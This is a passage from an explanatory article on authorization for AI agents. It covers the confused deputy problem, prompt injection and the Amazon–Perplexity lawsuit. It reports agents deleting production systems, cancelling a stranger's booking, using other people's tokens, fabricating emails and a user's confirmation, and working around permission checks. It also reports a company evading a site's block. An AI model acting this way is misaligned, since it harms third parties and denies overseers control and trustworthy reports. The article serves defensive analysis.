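The same rule exposes the company to 150 times as much loss with one agent as with Nia. When Nia did the work, the company didn't need a written limit on the total because her pace limited it. For an agent, the company needs to set an explicit limit on the total across all copies.

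A second signature also protects less when the signers are copies of the same model. For moderate-stakes actions, the six agencies suggest requiring approval from multiple agents, with a human as well when the stakes are high. If the approving agents run the same model and read the same email, whatever misled one may well mislead the others, and their agreement would then add little to a single approval. A check that compares the account number with the supplier's record would be more useful, because the email can't influence it.

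Reviewing logs after the fact is also less effective for agents than for employees. A hospital that checks its logs every week might catch a curious employee who has opened a handful of records, but an agent could have opened thousands by then. Rittenhouse and Johnson say that monitoring tools built around human behaviour don't work properly on agents because they can flag normal agent activity as suspicious. They advise collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent before tuning the detection rules. Help Net Security observes that they also advise starting with the highest-risk agents, which are therefore running while the data is being collected.

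Employees can also ask when they are unsure. Agents can too, and some companies want to build this in. SpruceID, an identity-software company, proposed in its comments to NIST that an agent needing more access should send a request to a human or another authorized agent. The approver should be able to understand the request without having followed the task. But the agent has to recognise that it needs to ask. The invoice agent already had enough access to pay the new account, so it would not have sent a request under this proposal. The six agencies want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Designers and operators can't require approval for every action, though, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

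### Which controls carry over

| Workplace control | What makes it work on employees | Does it work on agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | One person uses each account | Yes, if the log also records who the agent was acting for |
| A lock on the cabinet | It stays shut | Yes |
| A spending limit | The system refuses larger payments, and people work slowly | Only with a limit on the total for all copies |
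| A second signature | The signers make different mistakes | Only if the same text can't mislead both |
| Removing access after a job change | Someone updates the account | Yes, but it has to happen after each task |
| Reviewing logs afterwards | People fear getting caught | For investigation, but hardly as a deterrent |
| Broad access and common sense | People hold back | Not reliably |

An agent should therefore usually have narrower permissions than an employee doing the same work. In the access matrix, Nia and the invoice agent can both submit payments of up to €5,000. But the company also relied on Nia to question a strange bank account, work at a human pace and worry about keeping her job. The matrix doesn't include these safeguards, so the agent didn't acquire them with the permission. To compensate, the company could let the agent pay only accounts already in its supplier records,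 without changing Nia's entry.

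## How do agents with valid credentials end up doing what nobody permitted?

An outsider's email misled the invoice agent into paying an account nobody had approved. Other agents have exceeded their permission with no outsider involved, because they had more access than the task needed, interpreted an instruction too broadly or used someone else's credential. A thief can also use an agent's token without the agent's involvement. The receiving system gets a valid credential in every case, but the missing check differs, so a remedy for one failure may not prevent another.

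### A grant wider than the task

An agent that runs under its user's account has all of that user's access, even when it is doing one small job.

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro had a minor bug to fix in a live system. It chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and 13 hours of downtime followed, according to SC Media's *Why AI agents need their own identity*. Kiro had inherited elevated permissions from the engineer who deployed it, so its credential allowed the deletion even though its task was only to fix a bug. A person making the same change would have needed a second person's review, but nothing applied that rule to the agent.

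Amazon attributed the outage to misconfigured access controls. Art Poghosyan, who wrote the column, runs Britive, which sells access-management software, so he has an interest in that diagnosis, but it fits the facts. Fixing a minor bug rarely requires permission to delete the surrounding environment, and if Kiro had lacked that permission, its attempt would have returned an error.

Poghosyan also describes an incident at Meta in March 2026. An internal agent posted technical advice on an engineering forum without approval, and an engineer who followed the advice exposed company and user data to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours. The agent's credential allowed it to post. Its instructions required it to confirm with its user first, but nothing outside the agent enforced this.

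Agents that configure systems can also create excessive permissions themselves. Anthropic had its staff try out its Claude Opus 4.6 model before release and described the results in a February 2026 *system card*, a developer's published report on how a model behaved in testing. When narrow permissions failed, the model occasionally used overly broad ones. People take this shortcut too, and it leaves behind the kind of access that Kiro had.

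### An instruction taken too far

An instruction usually specifies a result and leaves most of the method open. An agent may try methods that a person would rule out without being told.

In August 2026, Australia's ABC reported on a man named Andrew who had asked his agent to book a popular gym class. He used OpenClaw, the platform that Okta's researchers attacked, with a Claude model. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent found that the gym's software would accept bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew was fourth on a waitlist, he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place, so Andrew was now third.

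Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't. The gym's software prevented customers from making reservations or joining waitlists for one another, but it didn't check whose account was involved in a cancellation. The agent could therefore remove a stranger from the waitlist but not put them back.

Andrew's login was valid throughout. It should have let the agent manage only his own bookings, but the flaw also let the agent cancel anyone's. The gym's software should have checked that a booking belonged to the account cancelling it. Requiring the agent to ask Andrew before changing anyone else's booking would also have helped, but only if something enforced that requirement.

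News reports disagree about the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked to move up the waitlist and the agent then removed the stranger. The Next Web, citing the ABC, reports that the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked. The order affects how responsible Andrew was. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide, but that argument is weaker if the agent had already acted. In either case, the agent lacked permission, because Andrew had no right to give away the stranger's place.

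The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called this *specification gaming*, which means achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The loophole was a software flaw, which made the action possible but not permitted. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests, described in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models' ability to reach outside systems did not make those systems permitted targets.

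Some agents overreach because their task is impossible. Anthropic tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately broken computer tasks. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes made one up and sent it. Its mail access allowed it to send messages, and nothing checked that the original email had ever existed. The model frequently used such workarounds even when its standing instructions discouraged them.

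Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes cases in which the model read permission into instructions that didn't contain it. In one case, a user had asked it to publish a web document, and an automatic check blocked it from overwriting a different file. The model then reasoned that the request covered that file too, only "less explicitly". In another case, a person had said not to edit a running job, but a subordinate agent treated an instruction from its supervising agent as approval to edit it.

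The same card reports that the model once made up a message in which the user confirmed a change to an experiment, then made the change. The model already had the access it needed to do this. Asking for confirmation doesn't protect the user if the agent can write the user's reply, so the system lacked a check that only the user could satisfy.

### A credential the agent came across

An agent that lacks access to something can stop, ask for access or look for another way in. Computers often contain credentials in configuration files and old scripts, and an agent that can read those files can find them. Whoever left a token there may have authorized only one program to use it for one purpose, but a bearer token works for any program that has it.

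During the internal trial of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub. The model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system and found another employee's access token. It used the token despite recognizing that it belonged to someone else. GitHub could verify that the token was valid but not that its owner was using it. The user's request did not give the model permission to use a colleague's token.

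In a second case from the trial, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for the messaging service Slack on the computer it was running on and used it to question a chatbot in a public channel from its user's account. This case is less clear-cut because the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer. Anthropic still counted it as irresponsible, reasonably, since letting an agent use a computer is not the same as letting it post publicly under the user's name. The model also had no way to tell whether someone had withheld the search tool on purpose or just not thought of it.

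The agent that wiped PocketOS's database and backups also used a credential it had found. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, slightly earlier than IT Brew does. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

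The agent needed a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the founder, Jer Crane, said the token was for adding and removing web domains. He had not known that it also worked for every other Railway operation, including deletion. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too.

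Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* notes that the token had no fine-grained limits, the deletion required no confirmation, and nothing separated the test environment from the live one for this action. Better judgement from the agent would also have helped, but any one of these checks could have prevented the loss without it.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and some of those companies could not find records for customers arriving to collect cars. Techzine reported that the last few months of data could not be fully recovered, but Financial Express says Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

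News coverage focused on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had broken its rules. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation afterwards whether or not it is true. The rule the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in Git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The deletion was a request to Railway, not a Git command, so the rule didn't strictly cover it. Even a better-worded rule would have been only an instruction to the model and could not have blocked the request.

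Anthropic reports that an even plainer warning failed to stop Claude Opus 4.6. The model turned on a setting whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED", a warning meant for employees, because it needed that setting to use an internal tool in an unsupported way.

### A stolen token

A thief who copies an agent's token can send requests without going through the model, so the model's training and instructions have no effect on them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Detection tools look for departures from an agent's normal behaviour, so they may miss a thief whose requests resemble the agent's.

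Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* reports that OpenClaw stored credentials as readable text, so any other program on the same computer could access them. Like the leaks in Okta's tests, this weakness makes theft easy, but it is not a confirmed theft from a real user.

A thief with the invoice agent's token could submit payments that Nia had never asked for if the payment service didn't require proof that the sender was the agent, such as a signature made with the agent's private key. The service would log these payments under the invoice agent's name, just as it does the €4,800 payment. Investigators could identify the thief's payments by comparing that log with the agent's own record of its tool calls, where they would not appear.

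### The original confused deputy

The €4,800 payment resembles a much older failure that involved no AI and no stolen credential. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this failure, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The program at fault was a compiler, which translates the code people write into a form a computer can run.

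1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT.
3. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX.
4. The same directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.
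5. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
6. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed.
7. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, which were lost.

The user had no right to change the billing records, and compiling a program didn't require changing them. The operating system identified the compiler correctly and applied its rules as written, but it checked the compiler's row of the access matrix instead of the user's.

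Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but every version had problems. It couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing all files in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added.

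Requiring both the user and the compiler to have permission would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics unless every user had permission to write to the statistics file. Hardy notes that this file needed protection too.

The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It needed its licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify which authority to use when it asked to open a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, so a request for (SYSX)BILL under the user's authority would fail. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files also needed protection. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

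### How capabilities avoid the problem

Hardy's solution was to identify files by capabilities instead of names. A name such as (SYSX)BILL only indicates which file someone means, so the system has to get the permission from somewhere else. At Tymshare, it used the compiler's permission. A capability both identifies the file and carries the right to use it, so the reference and the permission can't come from different sources.

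```
By name:
  user → compiler: the text "(SYSX)BILL"
  compiler → system: open "(SYSX)BILL"
  system: the compiler may write there → allow

By capability:
  user → compiler: a reference to a file the user may write to
  compiler: writes the debugging output through that reference
```

Under this design, the compiler has its own capability for the statistics file and receives another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing records has no capability for that file to give the compiler. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

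Modern operating systems can do something similar. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a version for Unix, where a program refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor. A separate launcher with limited access opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't gain access to another file by guessing a different number.

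The compiler still has to use the right capability for each job. Hardy's design requires it to specify a capability every time it writes, and an ordinary compiler can choose the right one reliably because its programmers decide in advance which capability to use for each output. The user can choose the file for the debugging output but can't change the code that selects the capability.

### Prompt injection

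An agent has no fixed division between its instructions and what it reads. The model receives its standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of its tools and any documents as one stream of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the model has to learn to respect them, and nothing guarantees that it will. Text in a document can therefore affect what the agent does as well as what it knows. *Prompt injection* is the placing of text in such a document to make the agent follow it as an instruction.

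Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization and a variant of the confused deputy. They suggest tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where each piece of information came from. For example, the invoice agent needs permission to read an email inbox, but the messages inside come from people who may have no authority at the company. Permission to read an email does not by itself authorize the agent to follow the instructions in it.

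The account number for the €4,800 payment came from the email, but the payment service checked the agent's permissions, not those of the email's sender. The sender could not have submitted the payment directly, just as the Tymshare user could not have written directly to the billing records.

In the six agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker controls a minor tool instead of sending an email. The agencies call this a confused deputy because the attacker's crafted requests make the agent do things an ordinary user could not. Other agents have come to trust the procurement agent's output, so the damage could spread beyond that agent's permissions.

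| | Tymshare's compiler | Invoice agent | Procurement agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its authority | Write to files in SYSX | Submit payments of up to €5,000 | Change contracts and approve payments |
| Who lacked that authority | The user | The email's sender | The attacker |
| What they supplied | A file name | A bank account number | Crafted requests |
| Whose permissions the system checked | The compiler's | The agent's | The agent's |

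Poghosyan proposes that an agent acting for a user be allowed to do only what both are permitted to do. This helps when an agent has more access than its user, but it would not have stopped the €4,800 payment. Nia and the invoice agent are each allowed to submit payments of up to €5,000, and neither limit restricts which account is paid.

A narrow capability could have stopped the payment, as could a token naming the account on file. The company would give the agent a separate capability for each approved invoice, valid for one payment of the invoiced amount to that account. A single capability to submit any payment up to €5,000 would not help, because the agent would still take the account number from whatever it had read.

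Narrow capabilities limit what a misled agent can do, but they don't prevent it from being misled. If the invoice agent had one capability for reading supplier records and another for sending email, a misleading message could cause it to send the records to a stranger. Both capabilities would be genuine, and the agent would be using each within its limits. Hardy's compiler avoided this kind of mistake because its programmers had decided in advance which capability to use for each output. An agent's model makes that choice after reading the message, so the message can influence it.

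Filtering out suspicious text is also hard. A prompt injection may contain an obvious command to ignore earlier instructions, but the email to Nia's company could be a polite notice of new bank details, indistinguishable from a genuine one.

Models follow injected instructions in tests. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had professional testers place hostile text where the model could see it while browsing the web. They made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without additional safeguards, 29.7% of the attempts that the model saw succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 71 of the scenarios. Safeguards greatly reduced the rate. Because the attackers were skilled and the scenarios were built for the test, the figures show that the model was vulnerable but don't measure how often ordinary web pages or emails mislead it.

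### How often it happens

News reports can't show how often agents exceed their permission. The gym case became public because Andrew spoke to a journalist, and the PocketOS case because the company's founder posted about it. An agent that quietly used the wrong token and finished the task would probably not make the news, and neither would one that stopped to ask for permission. Claude appears in many of the known cases, but this doesn't show that it behaves worse than other models, because Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of its models' failures and a company that looked less carefully would have fewer to report.

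Even developers can miss serious incidents in their own records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the open internet. One took place in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. The search looked for only one kind of unauthorized action, so four in 481 million is not the rate of all unauthorized actions.

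Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that, in monitored internal use, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized. This and related behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses).

That is rarer than it would be if measured by task, because one task can take hundreds of completions. If exactly 0.01% of completions contained a violation, and violations were independent, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one:

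1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

The true figure could be much lower than 0.01%, since that is an upper limit and violations may cluster in a few difficult tasks. It could also be higher if the monitoring missed some violations. The figure covers only one company's internal use of one model, and staff at an AI developer may give agents different tasks and access than an accounts department would.

Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour can give much higher rates. The Next Web mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, or about one for every six runs. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figure, which is based on single responses in mostly ordinary work.

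A company would also have difficulty measuring its own rate, because its logs show what each agent did and what the system allowed, but usually not what anyone had permitted. The payment service could report that every payment this week was within the limit. To count the unauthorized ones, someone would have to compare each payment with what Nia and her managers had agreed to, much of which may never have been written down.

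## Who is entitled to give the permission?

The authority to decide on a request is often split among several people or organizations. Nia can choose when the agent pays an approved invoice, but only the finance manager can change a supplier's record. If a bank runs the payment service, the bank can decide whether software agents may use it.

An American case about a shared password shows that one person's agreement may not be enough to authorize access. LendingTree, a financial-services company, sold access to information on its website. To get the information without paying LendingTree, Brian Rich paid an employee of one of its customers for that customer's username and password. Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), a law review article, uses the case to examine who can share a login. The employee had agreed to let Rich in, but Rich had no agreement with the employer, which had bought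 the access, or with LendingTree, which owned the website.

An AI agent's user is often entitled to use the account, and the only objection comes from the company whose computers the agent is using.

### Amazon and the shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the law firm WSGR, which relies on the court's description, customers can ask the Assistant to shop for them on Amazon, and it then works inside their Amazon accounts.

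1. The browser, running on the customer's computer, loads a page from Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The Assistant follows them in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore direct the shopping but never connect to Amazon's.

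Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in the *user-agent string*, the line of text that identifies a visitor's software to a website. Amazon says it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

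Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued in its complaint that a trespass is just as unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and said that users should be free to choose their own assistants.

### The customer's consent and Amazon's

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal US anti-hacking law, which allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company that sues must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

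On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. According to Courthouse News, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, Perplexity needed permission from both the customer and Amazon, and the customer could not give it on Amazon's behalf.

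The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook members' logins with their consent, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power then needed permission both from the members, who controlled their data and personal pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

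This division is sensible, because a customer who lets an assistant see an order history doesn't gain control over Amazon's machines. But every browser uses Amazon's machines on a customer's behalf, and few people would say that Apple needs Amazon's permission before Safari can fill in a delivery address. Perplexity made this comparison in court. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were sending the Assistant instructions, which is more than filling in a form.

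The injunction never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March that the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

### Who entered Amazon's computers

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. Their ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

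The judges focused on the word "access". The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and they read "whoever" to mean a person or company. They considered the Assistant a tool, however advanced, so it couldn't itself access Amazon's computers. Perplexity hadn't accessed them either, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as access. The customer had accessed them, using the Assistant.

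The judges also noted that the CFAA is a criminal law, and that courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed its own customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity get in. Cooley reports that the judges also doubted Amazon's evidence of harm, finding the risk of the Assistant choosing a worse price or product weak and abstract, and the cybersecurity concerns unconvincing.

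They did not overrule *Power Ventures*. In that case, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook, and the court assumed without discussion that this was access. A company that does access someone else's computers therefore still needs both permissions.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the August decision left several questions open. The court decided who had entered Amazon's computers, but not whether Amazon's objection made the entry "without authorization", or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also didn't decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as accessing a website, or whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws.

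The result depends heavily on where the software runs. Suppose Perplexity moved the browser from the customer's laptop to its own servers. The customer's request and Amazon's objection would be the same, but Perplexity would now connect to Amazon directly and might need Amazon's permission. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already works through its own virtual computer. It may be reasonable to use the software's location to decide who accessed Amazon's site, but that location has little to do with who should be able to refuse access.

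### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers do. If Amazon can show that those servers do more than the judges believed, the judges' August reasoning may not cover that activity.

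At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim about conduct by Perplexity's employees might be viable. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that the judge had since dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims. But the August decision was about the Assistant as the evidence then described it, so it doesn't guarantee that Perplexity will win on other versions.

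### Why "not a computer crime" doesn't mean "permitted"

Even a complete victory for Perplexity under the CFAA would not show that Amazon had permitted the Assistant, because a person can break a rule on using a computer system without violating the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money, although his department's policy forbade such searches. The Supreme Court described access as a gate that is either up or down. It held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the policy limited his reasons for searching and not the records he could open.

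The department had configured its database to let the sergeant search, but it had never permitted him to sell the results. The Court decided only that searching for that purpose was not a crime under the CFAA. It worried that the opposite reading would criminalize ordinary computer use, such as breaking a website's terms.

Someone with a working login can still violate the CFAA. Kerr describes the case of Robert Steele, who set up a hidden account while he was a system administrator and kept using it after he resigned. The company had neglected to change the password. In 2014 another federal appeals court held that his authorization had ended with his job, whether or not the password still worked. Unlike the sergeant, who misused access he still had, Steele no longer had any authorized access.

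Contracts can also forbid what the CFAA allows. The data company hiQ Labs copied public information from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that copying public data was not access "without authorization". The lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. According to Ropes & Gray, the case ended when hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

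The August ruling left Amazon the same route, as the judges said in a footnote that it could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A customer who sends in an agent that those terms prohibit may be breaking a contract, even if nobody has committed a computer crime. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that users may be the more appropriate target, because agency law makes people liable for what their agents do. It also reports that Amazon initially suspended some customers' accounts, then reversed course. Amazon may be pursuing Perplexity instead because it doesn't want to punish its own customers.

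### Kerr's test for shared passwords

Kerr's article proposes a rule, based on agency law, for deciding when someone can use another person's login. In agency law, an "agent" is someone who acts on another person's behalf and under their control, and the "principal" is the person the agent acts for. Both terms have narrower meanings here than in software engineering.

A company that gives someone an account authorizes only that person. If the account holder shares the password, Kerr would treat the other person's access as authorized only while that person acts as the account holder's agent. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to a Gmail account to collect students' assignments, which was legal because the assistant was acting for Kerr. Kerr considers Rich's access no different from using a stolen password, because Rich was acting for himself.

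An agent can also lose this protection partway through. Kerr compares passwords with house keys and describes a business owner who gave an employee a key to feed the pets. The permission covered only feeding the pets, and a court held that the employee trespassed by later using the same key to enter for another reason.

The company that owns the computers still has a say because it can close the account. Under Kerr's rule, breaking the terms of use gives the company a reason to close it, but the user's access remains authorized until the company does.

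The test seems to favour Perplexity as long as the Assistant only does the customer's shopping and the customer's account stays open. But Kerr wrote mainly about people sharing passwords, and it is less clear what should happen when the company accepts the customer but rejects the agent. The article warns that if users could pass on access without limit, owners could not choose who uses their networks, which supports Amazon's position.

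Kerr returned to the test in June 2026, in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, and asked whether Amazon's login protects a private space. Under earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, an owner's restrictions seem to count under the CFAA only if a login does so, and many shopping sites use accounts mostly to keep track of customers. Kerr leaves the question open. An account that holds someone's past orders and payment details looks fairly private, but the product pages that anyone can view do not.

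### The case for presuming permission

Wu (2026) goes further than Kerr. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for Harvard's law and technology journal, Wu argues that courts should presume that an agent carrying out a user's task has the user's access rights, wherever the software runs. To defeat the presumption, a platform would have to identify a particular access that served the AI company's own ends. An agent could log in to buy the shampoo a customer asked for, but the company could not use the same login to collect data for its own projects.

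Wu gives three reasons. Agency law already treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and has rules for a helper who strays from the job. *Van Buren* makes authorization depend on whether a person may enter, so a person who may enter shouldn't lose that right by choosing the wrong software. And a criminal law has to give fair warning, which is difficult if guilt depends on technical details the user can't see.

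Perplexity's disguise is the hardest fact to reconcile with this argument. Wu replies that Amazon's barrier targeted the customer's choice of software while the customer's login remained valid, so getting around it was not like bypassing a password check. This is a reasonable reading of anti-hacking law but a weaker argument about permission, because Perplexity knew that Amazon objected and made the objection harder to enforce.

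The presumption also depends on whether the agent served the user or the AI company, so it does not account for a prompt injection that makes the agent serve an outsider. If a hostile web page caused a shopping agent to order the wrong goods, the presumption would still hold because the AI company would have gained nothing. That may be the right result when deciding whether the company hacked the shop, but it would not mean that the customer had permitted the order.

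### The case for letting Amazon decide

Amazon has reasons for wanting a say that don't depend on the CFAA. In a letter to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) argued that the Assistant put customers' data at risk. It said Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. It added that by hiding the agent, Perplexity interfered with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks.

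Amazon's strongest argument is that the Assistant hides that it is an agent. If it looks like an ordinary browser, Amazon can't easily give it narrower access than the customer has or stop it separately when something goes wrong. Customers may accept a risk to their own accounts, but the company also has to protect everybody else's. Andrew's gym booking shows why, since the person who lost a place on the waitlist had never agreed to let Andrew's agent act.

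Amazon also argues that a business should be free to choose which intermediaries it deals with. When it blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September 2026, a spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use what people shared without seeing their passwords.

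The restaurant comparison only partly works, because a delivery app offers a restaurant's food to the public, while the Assistant helps someone who already has an Amazon account. Amazon also has a commercial motive for objecting. Perplexity said that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, and Wu notes that Amazon runs its own agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites. Amazon's security concerns may still be valid, but its commercial motive is a reason to check whether a ban is broader than those concerns require.

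In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says that websites need to be able to turn away hostile visitors, but that they will claim more control than they need. He also says that if every site can set its own conditions, people may break some without realising it.

A reasonable rule for agent developers is to honor a service's clear refusal, even where ignoring it might be legal. Customers can decide what happens to their own money and data, but they can't give permission on Amazon's behalf. US courts have not settled whether the law should always back such a refusal.

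### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law has two concepts that help with the €4,800 payment. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told it to do and whatever is necessary or incidental to that, judged by how the agent could reasonably understand the principal's wishes. It has *apparent authority* when an outsider reasonably believes that it may act, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. If an employer has privately told a shop manager not to place large orders, the manager has no actual authority to place one, but a supplier who doesn't know about the ban may still be able to hold the employer to the order.

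These rules are about people and companies. A court would probably treat the invoice agent as a tool and look at what the company and the payment service each did. But suppose the agent is a human clerk who has received the same instructions.

| Payment | Actual authority | Apparent authority, from the payment service's position |
|---|---|---|
| €4,800 to the supplier's account on file | Yes | Yes |
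| €4,800 to the account in the email | No | Probably |
| €6,200 that the finance manager approved, with the limit still at €5,000 | Yes | No |

Nia's instruction covered only the account on file. She had no power to accept the new account, so she couldn't have passed that power on to the clerk. The clerk's mistake might be excusable because the email looked genuine and Nia would probably want the supplier paid, but neither reason would give the clerk authority to use the new account.

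The payment service received a valid token and a request within the limits the company had set, so it could reasonably conclude that the company had authorized the payment. The company might therefore be bound by the payment, even though nobody there had allowed it. But the company's contract with the service and the laws on payments might divide the loss differently.

The email's sender could not use the same argument. Apparent authority has to come from the principal, and the company had done nothing to suggest that its agent could accept new bank details by email. If the sender was a fraudster, they would also know that the request was false, and the company would normally still owe the real supplier €4,800.

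If the supplier really had changed banks, the finance manager could approve the payment afterwards. Under agency law this is *ratification*, which generally has the same effect as if the principal had authorized the act from the start. That would settle the company's legal position, but the company would still need to fix whatever had let the agent pay without approval.

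## How can a person hand an agent part of their authority?

Nia can pay approved invoices, and she wants the agent to do this for her. If she gave it her login, it could also do everything else she can. To hand over only part of her authority, she needs a credential that shows the payment service who is acting, for whom, and within what limits.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for software to act for a person. In *impersonation*, the agent gets a credential that identifies it as Nia, so the payment service can't tell the agent from Nia. In *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the credential names both Nia and the agent.

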